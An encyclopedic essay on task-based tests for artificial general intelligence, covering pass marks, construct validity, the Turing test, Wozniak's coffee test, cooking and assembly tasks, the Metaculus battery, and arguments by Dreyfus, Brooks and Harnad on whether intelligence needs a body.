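# Task-based tests for artificial general intelligence: cooking, other physical tasks, and whether any list covers human intelligence

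## What a task test for general intelligence consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence whose abilities are about as broad as a human's. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it does not meet this definition. Adams, Arel and colleagues point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) that it could not apply its skill to any other problem until people had substantially reprogrammed it. A system that learned chess, then bookkeeping, then Portuguese, as one person might, would be a much better candidate. The proposed tests for AGI differ on how broad a system's abilities must be and how good it must be at each task.

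Many of those tests are task batteries, which are fixed sets of tasks, with pass marks, that together make up one test. In a small made-up example, the system must cook an omelette in a kitchen it has never been in, sit a school-leaving exam in history, and settle a customer's billing complaint over the telephone.

### The step that carries the dispute

Someone who takes a pass on this battery as proof of AGI reasons like this:

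1. The system passes the omelette, the exam and the complaint.
2. Those tasks represent human intelligence.
3. So the system is generally intelligent.

Nearly all the disagreement is about whether the tasks represent human intelligence. Checking whether a system passes them is mostly a practical matter, and the conclusion follows for anyone who accepts both premises.

That claim is hard to check because nobody can measure intelligence directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with a person's height, which can be measured with a tape measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. A history exam whose markers reward neat handwriting has low construct validity as a test of historical knowledge. Researchers usually look for evidence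 of construct validity by comparing tests. Two tests of the same ability should give similar results, and should agree with each other more than with tests of something else. This is hard to do for an AGI battery because there is no accepted test of AGI to compare it with.

Even tests with much narrower targets than general intelligence often have weak construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, nearly half were measuring something whose definition experts dispute.

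Construct validity includes coverage, the extent to which the tasks in a battery represent everything the battery is meant to measure. The omelette battery has poor coverage because nothing in it requires the system to remember anything from one week to the next. Adams and colleagues tried to address coverage by listing fourteen areas of human competence, including perception, memory, social interaction, planning and motivation, and requiring the tasks in a test suite to cover all of them together. They wrote that a precise list was beyond the science of the day and that theirs was an intuitive aid to thinking up tasks.

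A sampling frame, the list or population from which a test's designers draw its tasks, would help. For a battery of jobs, the frame could be a national register of occupations. With a frame, designers can pick tasks at random and calculate how much evidence a pass provides. A system that can do 80% of the tasks in the frame will pass three random tasks about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so three tasks are far too few to distinguish it from a system that can do everything. It will pass twenty only about 1% of the time. This arithmetic does not apply to the omelette battery, because its tasks were not drawn from a list. Choosing tasks for convenience is common. About one in eight of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew all their items from readily accessible data. They give the example of exams that forbid calculators, which use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic,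 so a model's score on them does not predict how it will handle larger numbers.

### The choices that fix the verdict

Suppose now that a system takes the omelette battery, and that some people take it too. All the figures are imaginary.

| Task | The system | An average adult | Someone who does it for a living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omelettes in ten unfamiliar kitchens | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| History exam | 88% | 45% | 90% |
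| Complaints settled | 70% | 55% | 85% |

Whether the system passes depends first on the pass mark. It passes if it needs 50% on every task, but fails if it needs 70%, because its omelette score is too low. If the designers average the three scores instead, the system gets 73% and clears a 70% mark, because its exam score offsets its omelette score. Real pass marks vary just as much. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest in working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, had a pass mark of 90%, and the best of four entrants in 2016 got 58%, according to Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*.

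Designers often justify a pass mark by pointing to human performance, so they must choose which humans to compare against. Our system beats the average adult on two of the three tasks but loses to professionals on all three. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Google DeepMind's 2023 scale of AGI levels rates a system "emerging" if it equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, but does not specify the tasks.

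The choice of tasks can determine the result of the test. If a system falls short of the average adult only at making an omelette, it will beat the adult on everything left in the test once that task is removed. Designers can do this without being dishonest. Adams and colleagues warn that it is easy to fit the tasks to the limits of the testing environment, and researchers with only a text interface will tend to think of tasks that need only text.

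How to interpret a score also depends on how much the system was prepared for the task. A 60% success rate in those ten kitchens would be remarkable if the engineers had heard about the omelettes that morning, but if they had spent a year rehearsing there, it would be poor and little guide to performance in an eleventh kitchen. A battery therefore needs a rule on how much task-specific training it allows. In one scenario that Adams and colleagues describe, a system has to learn a range of video games, including some that its developers did not know about beforehand. Written exams pose the same problem, because a language model's training data may include the questions.

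Under the single-system rule, one AI system must pass every task in the battery. A company can't enter a cooking robot for an omelette, a language model for an exam and a telephone agent for a complaint, and call the three one product. Adams and colleagues called this approach the "big switch statement", after the programming construct that picks which piece of code to run. They did not rule out that human intelligence works somewhat like that, and they noted that if the tasks demand learning, even the specialised programs would have to do a lot of it. The rule is probably hard to apply, since someone has to decide how loosely joined the parts may be before they count as several systems.

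Last, someone has to judge the results. A householder may praise a bad omelette out of politeness, and a telephone company may count a complaint as settled when the customer has given up. *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) proposed a series of events modelled on the decathlon, with scoring as objective as possible. People would decide how to score and weight each event, and computers would do the rest. This would keep politeness from affecting the scores, but people would still decide how much each task counts.

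Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the common claim that a system is better than the average human at cognitive tasks depends on unstated choices about which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort to use.

### From one conversation to many tests

The best-known test of machine intelligence has only one task. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the version that became standard, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then says which is the person.

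Turing argued that this one task could cover a wide range of abilities because questions and answers can bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The interrogator can move from sonnets to addition to chess. Turing deliberately left out bodies. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, which Turing considered an advantage because it separates physical from intellectual capacities. He thought it would be as unfair to mark a machine down for failing to shine in a beauty contest as to mark a man down for losing a race against an aeroplane. He also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

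Other early researchers described the goal in terms of work. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the early forecasts to their original texts, notes that Simon also expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings. Most quotations omit this. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine credited Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, with something closer to a battery of tests, in which the machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The list still circulates under Minsky's name, although he denied having said it.

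By the 2010s, many researchers thought conversation was too narrow a test and too easy to cheat on. A 2012 paper by Adams and colleagues, which grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, proposed seven scenarios instead of a single test. These included learning video games, working through a school reading curriculum, and the coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's house.

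Two years later, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled about a third of the judges at a University of Reading event. News spread that a machine had passed the Turing test. The chatbot had fooled the judges largely by dodging questions. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it suggested three and changed the subject.

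The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, with Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso, set out to replace the Turing test. They first looked for a single better test, but gave up because there is no single test of athletic prowess either. In January 2015 they gathered some 50 researchers in Austin, Texas. The journalist Jia You (2015) reported in *Science* that the plan was to narrow the proposals to three to five competitions. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) introduced the proposals that followed, which included school science exams, questions about videos and a construction task for robots.

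Machines later passed the original game. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes messaging a person and an AI system at the same time. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of its games, well above the 50% expected from guessing. It reached that rate only when instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When simply instructed to seem human, it won 36% of its games. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%.

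Whether a system passes depends heavily on the pass mark. Interrogators mistook the uncoached GPT-4.5 for a human 36% of the time, so they were right 64% of the time, which meets Turing's forecast of 70% or less. At least among the undergraduates, it fails the stricter standard that Jones and Bergen used, which requires interrogators to do no better than chance. ELIZA misses Turing's figure by only seven points.

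The result did not settle whether AGI had arrived. Interrogators mostly made small talk and probed knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games, so their questions covered far less than Turing expected free questioning to cover. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added longer, fifteen-minute games, and the newer GPT-5 still won 59% of them. They suggest that the game may measure how humanlike a system seems more than how intelligent it is, and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

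More than a year after the 73% result, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The test applied six families of AGI definition to evidence from 2024 and 2025. One family supported the claim and three did not. The fifth required evidence about jobs to settle the question, and the sixth did not produce a yes-or-no answer. A single author did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight. But missing data about the machines is unlikely to explain such wide disagreement over the same evidence.

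People still disagree about which tasks, if any, could stand for human intelligence. Some want the test to include everyday physical tasks such as cooking, because much of ordinary human competence lies in dealing with objects and places. Supporters of the embodiment thesis go further and hold that human-like intelligence depends on having, or having had, a body that senses the world and acts on it. Others would test mental abilities without requiring a body, and take their list of abilities from psychology, for instance from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which classifies human mental abilities using correlations between test scores. Advocates of employment tests would draw the tasks from paid work, where employers and customers already decide what counts as doing the job. Some critics reject every fixed list because they think general intelligence appears in tasks that nobody prepared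 for.

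## The case for everyday physical tasks such as cooking

Making dinner in an unfamiliar house takes so many different abilities that a machine able to do it is probably quite general, and an AGI test with no such task misses much of what people use their intelligence for. These claims are more modest than the embodiment thesis and don't depend on it.

### A cup of coffee in a stranger's house

The best-known household test began as a prediction that no machine would ever pass it. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, told the Brazilian technology magazine IDG Now that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (July 2007) quotes the interview at length. Wozniak argued that a person has to know a great deal before starting to make the coffee. A robot would have to walk to the house, open the door properly, take a wrong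 turn, go back, find the kitchen and work out which object might be a coffee machine. He thought that people need 10 or 20 years to learn all this, partly by watching others, and that nobody could program it directly.

Other people turned the prediction into a test, including Adams and colleagues, who made it one of their seven scenarios in 2012. By March 2015 Wozniak no longer said "never". Weber (2015), in *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*, reports that Wozniak challenged inventors at a Chicago trade show to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. The usual wording today is stricter because it requires a house the robot does not know. In November 2025, bettors on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a robot passing this stricter version before 2029 at 56%.

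The obvious objection is that engineers could build a machine that makes coffee and does nothing else. Charcoal Design raised it in a post within weeks of the interview, arguing that people have to learn to walk and find their way around, but engineers can build those abilities into a robot. Deep Blue's programmers did the learning that Kasparov had to do himself, and wrote down the results. Charcoal Design held that this approach would work for any complex task "as long as we can fully understand the problem in advance".

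Engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore later did something similar with furniture. Their robot assembled an IKEA chair using conventional code rather than machine learning, according to Scientific American. The robot was well engineered, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

The reply depends on the words "in advance", because engineers can't understand a stranger's kitchen in advance. They don't know whether the owner has an espresso machine or instant coffee, where the cups are, or whether a dog is asleep in front of the fridge. The robot has to work out for itself what its programmers would otherwise have worked out for it. Wozniak's own house would therefore be a poor place for the test after the first attempt or two, since the engineers would know it by then.

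The task has to be open-ended as well as unfamiliar. Robot vacuum cleaners cope with homes that their makers have never seen, yet they are very narrow machines. Making coffee is a borderline case, since a well-funded company could probably collect examples of every common coffee machine. Cooking is harder to prepare for because the diner can ask for almost anything. But a robot that cooks well might be unable to do anything else, which is one reason to include cooking in a battery of tests and apply the single-system rule.

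### What a simple meal demands

Suppose a robot has to make pasta with tomato and garlic sauce for two people in a flat it has never entered. The owner points to the kitchen and leaves the robot to cook.

| Demand | In this kitchen | Mental, motor or both |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The only large pan is in the oven, because the cupboards are full | Both: the robot must guess where to look, then open doors and move things |
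| Recognising tools | The hob is a sheet of black glass with touch controls and a child lock | Mental |
| Substitution | There is no colander, but a pan lid can hold back the pasta | Mental |
| Timing | The garlic burns quickly, and the pasta and sauce should be ready together | Both: a good schedule fails if the arm is too slow |
| Force control | The robot has to slice a small clove and twist a tight lid off a glass jar | Motor |
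| Safety | A toddler wanders in while a pan handle is sticking out over the edge | Both: the robot must see the danger and move the pan without spilling it |
| Recovery from error | The water boils over and half the pasta lands on the floor | Both: the robot must notice, change the plan and clean up |

A written exam could test two of the seven demands quite well. An examiner could show a photograph of the hob and ask how to turn it on, or ask what to use in place of a colander. The four demands marked "both" are the main reason to use a real kitchen, because in those the thinking and the moving affect each other. For example, a robot with a slow arm must know how slow the arm is so that it can take the garlic off the heat earlier.

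The same mixture of demands makes a failure hard to interpret. Burnt garlic could result from a bad plan or a slow motor, and a judge who records only "fail" doesn't capture which. Scoring the seven demands separately would help, but it would make the test longer and more complicated.

Recovery probably matters more than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. Suppose a meal takes 50 small actions, and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the meal, the robot succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it succeeds about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰). This assumes that mistakes are independent, which they often aren't, but it shows why a robot that repairs its mistakes can be more reliable than one that makes fewer but doesn't repair them.

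### Why hold the test in a home

In the 2022 open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus wrote that engineers build roads in much the same way from one town to the next, but every home is different and has its own dangers. He concluded that a general-purpose domestic robot would need far more general intelligence than a self-driving car.

Marcus worried more broadly that AI systems that learn from large amounts of data do well in common situations, where examples are plentiful, but badly in unusual ones. His example was a Tesla that had just driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport after its owner "summoned" it. He argued that people handle unusual situations better because they have many ways of reasoning with incomplete information.

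A home is a good place to look for this weakness because so many different rare things can turn up there that at least one is likely to. Suppose there are a hundred possible oddities, such as a dead burner or a jar of sugar labeled "salt", and each occurs in one kitchen in a hundred. If they occur independently, about 63% of kitchens have at least one. Marcus was writing about the systems of 2022 and did not think the problem was unsolvable, so newer systems may have less trouble with rare events. The test would still be useful, since trying a robot in many unfamiliar kitchens is a direct way to find out whether they do.

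Testers can also use an existing register of addresses as a sampling frame for kitchens. A robot that can cope with only 90% of homes has about a 4% chance of succeeding in all 30 homes chosen at random, so success in all 30 would be strong evidence of its ability in kitchens, though not of unrelated abilities such as passing a history exam. In practice, the households that agree to let a robot in may be tidier or richer than average.

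Cooking also has the advantage that nearly anyone can tell whether dinner has arrived and is fit to eat, while checking a mathematical proof or a long computer program takes an expert. This helps if the aim is to settle a public argument about whether AGI exists. A diner is a less reliable judge of safety, however. Undercooked chicken can look fine on the plate, and a guest in the next room will not know that the robot left the gas on for ten minutes.

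The last argument rests on Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get computers to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but had great trouble giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been refining their senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities work without conscious effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because people are not very good at it. On this account, how difficult a task feels is a bad guide to how much processing it takes, and a test made up only of tasks that feel difficult will leave out most of what the brain does.

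The paradox does not by itself make a physical task a test of intelligence, since robots would also struggle to catch flies as a frog does. Charcoal Design's post made a similar point about dogs, after Wozniak remarked that a pet is smarter than any computer. A dog dealt with the physical world better than any robot of 2007 but could never learn chess, and the post classed it as a specialised machine for solving certain problems.

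Unlike catching flies, cooking is a task no dog or frog can do. It requires an animal's skill at seeing and moving, but also planning ahead, reading a packet and thinking to use a pan lid as a colander. This seems to be the best reason to choose cooking over a purely athletic task such as running across rough ground.

### Flat-pack furniture and toy blocks

Assembling furniture has a similar appeal, and it also requires following written instructions. Vice's *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics* described an "Ikea test" that came out of the 2015 workshop in Austin. A machine would have to see the parts, interpret the instructions and eventually put the furniture together. Marcus told Vice that contestants could start in simulation but would need a real robot and real objects to win outright.

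Charles Ortiz, who ran an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance, proposed the Construction Challenge. According to Gizmodo's *8 Possible Alternatives To The Turing Test*, he objected that the Turing test concentrates on verbal behaviour and neglects perception and physical action. His challenge would therefore require a robot to answer questions about what it was doing while it built. *Am I Human?* (Marcus, 2017) includes a guide by the journalist John Pavlus that describes a second track, in which a robot gets toy blocks and increasingly open requests: build a wall, build a house, attach a garage to the house. Ortiz could not see how anyone would cheat at this, and said that doing such things as well as children routinely do was an enormous challenge.

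In another version, which Jia You described in 2015, a person and a machine would each control a robotic arm, playing with a toy and chatting about it, while a judge rated how human the machine's performance was. Bad hardware would handicap both players, since the person would also have to use a robotic arm, and this addresses the problem of interpreting failure.

Tests of physical construction are slow and hard to automate. Simulation is quicker, but Ortiz warned that it is only an approximation, because a real object may slip or catch a breeze. Despite this limitation, two recent benchmarks test parts of the task without a physical robot.

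*Flat-Pack Bench* (2026) has 602 multiple-choice questions about 50 videos of people assembling IKEA furniture, including questions about which parts connect and when. People got more than 94% right and the best of about two dozen AI systems got about 41%, according to *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*, a summary by the radio station 101.5 The Fox. The systems didn't have to assemble anything, so motors or grippers can't explain their low scores.

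*BuilderBench* (2025) is closer to Ortiz's toy blocks. An AI agent controls a simulated robot, practises without supervision, and then has to build structures it has not seen before. The benchmark has more than 42 structures. Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents built on language models such as GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash failed the hard tasks. They put some of the blocks in place but usually did not discover the key skill that a structure required.

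These results support the view that physical tasks require abilities that a system can lack even if it converses fluently. They are less informative about the newest systems, because OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and the gaps may be smaller.

### Marcus's five tasks

Cooking entered the argument about AGI dates in May 2022, when Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet and, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, drew up five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

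1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which Marcus presented as an extension of Wozniak's coffee test.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together.
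5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus ordered the tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise. Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake and others joined in (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*), but Musk did not reply. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three tasks, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general".

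Because Musk never took the bet, nobody settled the detailed rules, and any score for late 2026 is an estimate. The proof task looks closest to done, since AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of new research mathematics. Models can also take in whole novels and films and discuss the characters' motives, though Marcus set no threshold for "reliably" or "accurately". They write programs of well over 10,000 lines but, like professional programmers, seldom meet the "bug-free" standard. Cooking looks furthest away, since Manifold's page still described the coffee test as unpassed in November 2025 and cooking competently requires much more than making coffee.

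If that estimate is roughly right, a single model could soon meet Marcus's condition, or may already do so, by passing the film, novel and proof tasks without ever cooking. The three-of-five rule makes cooking optional, which is odd given that Marcus thinks domestic work needs so much general intelligence. If cooking tests something the other four tasks miss, it should be compulsory.

### The Metaculus battery

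The forecasting site Metaculus has a battery in which the physical task is compulsory. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters for the date when a single unified software system would meet four criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them:

- **Conversation.** The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio. The test is "adversarial", meaning that the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
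- **Assembly.** The system puts together a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from instructions that a person could read.
- **Knowledge.** The system scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, widely known as MMLU.
- **Coding.** The system solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

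The knowledge criterion varies between copies of the question. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy from February 2026, requires the 90% average but sets no minimum for each subject, so a system could fail law badly and still meet the criterion.

"Unified" means that the system must be able, for example, to report its progress aloud and name the parts while it builds the car. This requirement repeats the single-system rule and adds a practical way to check it.

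The assembly criterion applies to the system "when equipped with appropriate actuators", the parts that produce movement. The AI's makers can therefore attach it to whatever arms and hands suit the job, and the criterion tests whether the software can control them. Treating the body as equipment fits the modest claim for physical tasks. This only partly solves the hardware problem, because a demonstration still requires someone to build hands good enough to fit very small parts.

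Assembling a model car is also much more predictable than cooking dinner. The kit always contains the same parts, and the instructions give the order. Engineers could practise on that exact model for a year, and a single successful demonstration is enough. The criterion therefore tests dexterity and patience over a long sequence of steps, but barely tests the ability to handle the variety that makes unfamiliar kitchens hard. The question can even resolve without a demonstration, if the developers state confidently and credibly that their system could meet all the criteria. It can also resolve by a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts.

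The forecast has moved back and forth. The dates below come from stored copies of the page, three from Metaculus (February 2025, October 2025 and December 2026) and two from Longterm Wiki (February 2026 and *Metaculus AGI Question* from March).

| Date of the copy | Forecast date for the first general AI system |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 |
| 13 October 2025 | October 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
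| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 |

The forecast moved about three and a half years later during 2025 and then moved almost all the way back. That swing is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In February 2025 they gave a 50% chance of a date between October 2026 and April 2038, with the rest split evenly between earlier and later dates.

A single date for the whole battery also does not show which task forecasters expect to take longest. The car task is a plausible candidate. Leading models already average above 90% on the exam questions, so those are unlikely to take longest. In October 2025, the forecast for a "weakly general" system, whose battery has no robotic task, was August 2027. That was about six years earlier than the forecast for this battery, although the two batteries also differ in other ways.

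## The case that intelligence needs a body

Some people take the kitchen test as a reason to think that an AGI must have a body. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AGI must pass every task in the battery.
2. The battery includes cooking dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.
3. Cooking dinner requires sensing and moving things.
4. So an AGI must have a body.

The Queensland Brain Institute has published a version of this argument for general readers. It uses the coffee test and reports that some scientists see building robots as the surest way to create truly intelligent machines.

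The conclusion is only as strong as the decision to put cooking on the list. If the list also included donating blood, the same reasoning would show that an AGI must have blood, even though giving blood has nothing to do with intelligence. Cooking has a lot to do with intelligence, but mainly because a cook has to search, plan, improvise and recover from mistakes. That is a good reason to test a system by having it cook, but it doesn't show that searching and planning depend on having arms. Similarly, a handwritten history exam requires a hand that can hold a pen, but a candidate with a broken wrist may dictate the answers because the exam is meant to test knowledge of history.

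Anyone who thinks AGI needs a body therefore has to argue for the embodiment thesis directly. If the thesis is right, it is a reason to put cooking on the list.

### Four meanings of "embodied"

Step 4 is also ambiguous, because "having a body" could mean at least four things. A system might have a body permanently, as a person does. It might be software that can control a body when someone connects it to one. It might direct a person or a robot remotely, watching through a camera and giving instructions. Or it might act only in a simulated world, where it moves a virtual hand.

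| Task | The least that the task requires |
|---|---|
| Dinner in a stranger's kitchen | Control of a connected body, or remote direction if the rules allow a helper |
| The Metaculus model car | Control of a connected body, since the makers may supply the actuators |
| BuilderBench's block structures | Action in a simulated world |
| Flat-Pack Bench's questions about furniture | None of the four: watching the videos is enough |
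| A billing complaint by telephone | None of the four |

None of these tasks requires a permanent body. The makers could hire a robot for the evening and return it after dinner.

Remote direction is the hardest of the four to judge. Suppose a language model guides a person through the pasta dinner over a video call. If the helper cooks well, the instruction "make some pasta" would be enough, because the helper can work out the steps without the model. A fair test would need a helper who follows instructions literally and lets the garlic burn unless the model intervenes. Even then, the helper supplies the grip and balance. That is a problem for anyone who thinks skilled movement is part of intelligence, though not for someone who only wants to test planning.

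So the argument from tasks can establish at most that an AGI must be able to operate a body that someone lends it, which is a much weaker claim than the embodiment thesis.

### Dreyfus and Brooks on skill without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case that intelligence needs a body. He complained that AI researchers had to explain intelligent behaviour without mentioning the body, since their computers had none. He thought they were following a tradition, from Plato to Descartes, that treats the body as an obstacle to reason.

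Dreyfus's alternative starts from skilled coping, the everyday handling of things without thinking about rules. *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes how people progress from novice to expert. A novice cook might follow the rule "fry the garlic for one minute", while an expert smells when it is ready and may be unable to state any rule that covers every pan and hob. Adding more rules doesn't help much, because the cook then needs further rules about when each one applies. Dreyfus concluded that people cope because they have bodies with needs and trained responses, and because they grew up among other people. He thought a machine with human-like intelligence would therefore need a body and a society more or less like ours. On this view, connecting a chatbot to a robot arm would not be nearly enough.

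Dreyfus's arguments have held up unevenly. He was attacking programs that engineers wrote as explicit facts and rules, and AI systems that learn from examples have since overtaken them. But those systems also have trained responses that nobody can state as rules, and many of them learned these without a body. Dreyfus's doubts about machinery aged badly. He argued that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which Papert (1968) mocked in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and robots have since beaten amateur players.

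Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion by building robots. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), he proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that to build an intelligent system, engineers must connect its internal representations to the world through sensors and actuators rather than typed input and output. Brooks held that "the world is its own best model", so a robot that can look at a room often enough has little need for a stored description of it.

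Brooks's robot Allen had three layers of control. The lowest moved it away from objects detected by sonar, more strongly when they were nearer, and stopped it if something was right in front of it. The next layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds. The top layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, while the lower layers continued to avoid obstacles. Allen seemed to an onlooker to have goals, but much of its behaviour came from simple reactions that didn't involve any goals. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he argued more generally that explicit models of the world get in the way for simple kinds of intelligence.

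Brooks extended this to human intelligence with an argument from evolution, similar to Moravec's. He inferred that because language and reasoning evolved late, they are "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He rejected the rival reading, that symbols were the great invention and engineers can start with them, because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his.

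The rival reading looks much better now, because engineers did start with language and the resulting models write proofs of new mathematics, while the robots that followed Allen did not go on to use language. Still, language models depend indirectly on the billions of years of evolution, because they learn from text written by humans, who are a product of it. In his 2025 post *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Brooks still describes embodied intelligence as his career's work.

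### Symbol grounding and the Total Turing Test

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how a machine's words could mean anything to the machine. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown symbol leads to a definition made of more unknown symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad thought that a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that its output has meaning only in the heads of the people who interpret it.

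His solution was to tie some words to the senses. A system would learn to recognise horses and stripes by sight and attach a name to each. It could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. The word "zebra" would be connected to the world through "horse" and "stripes". The example helps both sides of the dispute, because it shows why some direct experience might be necessary and how much a system with a little experience can learn from words.

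Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, turned the idea into the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything that people can do among real objects and people, in a way that people can't distinguish from a human's. This solves the coverage problem by leaving nothing out, but nobody could administer the test in full. A robot would also fail if it noticeably outperformed people, for example by making an omelette in nine seconds.

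The psychologist Shane Mueller tried to make such a test practical. In *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008), he distinguished performing at least as well as a person from being indistinguishable from one, and lowered the target to a typical two-year-old. His Cognitive Decathlon had about 20 tasks, such as finding a red light in a cluttered room and copying how someone uses a device. Entrants could have a robotic or virtual body. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for the design but not for the later phases that would have used it.

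Harnad had two main reasons for requiring a robot. One came from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined himself following a rulebook that lets him answer Chinese messages perfectly, although he understands no Chinese. He argued that if he can run the whole program without understanding, then running it can't be what makes a computer understand. Harnad pointed out that this argument fails for a machine that has to see. Searle would either receive only the signals from the machine's camera, in which case he isn't doing everything the machine does, or look at the objects himself, in which case he really sees them.

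This shows that seeing involves more than following rules for symbols, but it doesn't show that understanding a sentence requires seeing, which the embodiment thesis depends on. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the whirlwind*, also found Harnad's case for adding a robot unconvincing, and argued that it conflicts with Harnad's own view that no behaviour gives even probable evidence of a mind.

Harnad's other reason was that he doubted a machine could pass even the typed test without a robot's abilities, although that test doesn't examine them directly. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" after learning about them only from hearsay. French, in *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), went further and argued that only something with an essentially human body and a human life could pass a rigorous typed test.

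These predictions have fared badly, since language models have passed for human in short typed games. Harnad and French had longer or tougher questioning in mind, so the games don't strictly refute their predictions, but the models now talk sensibly about cups and kettles however long the conversation. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad calls the models' abilities surprising but maintains that they completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the link between words and what people sense and do. He suggests that patterns in human language at very large scale partly explain the models' coherence.

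That reply keeps the claim about meaning but makes it much less relevant to AGI tests. If a machine can do everything a person does with language while its words mean nothing to it, the missing meaning will not lower its score on any language task. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) adds that Harnad's original argument was aimed only at programs built from explicit symbols. Language models are neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, and Harnad also proposed using neural networks to connect names to objects. However, his networks would have learned from the senses, not from text alone.

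### Recent defenders and the Tong test

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that embodiment is necessary for AGI and the key to demonstrating it. They point out that even an abstract plan has to respect physical facts. A robot can't plan a route without knowing how low the ceiling is and how much weight the floor will bear. They also consider the question "can I eat this banana?" Knowing whether it is ripe enough ultimately depends on somebody having eaten bananas of that shade.

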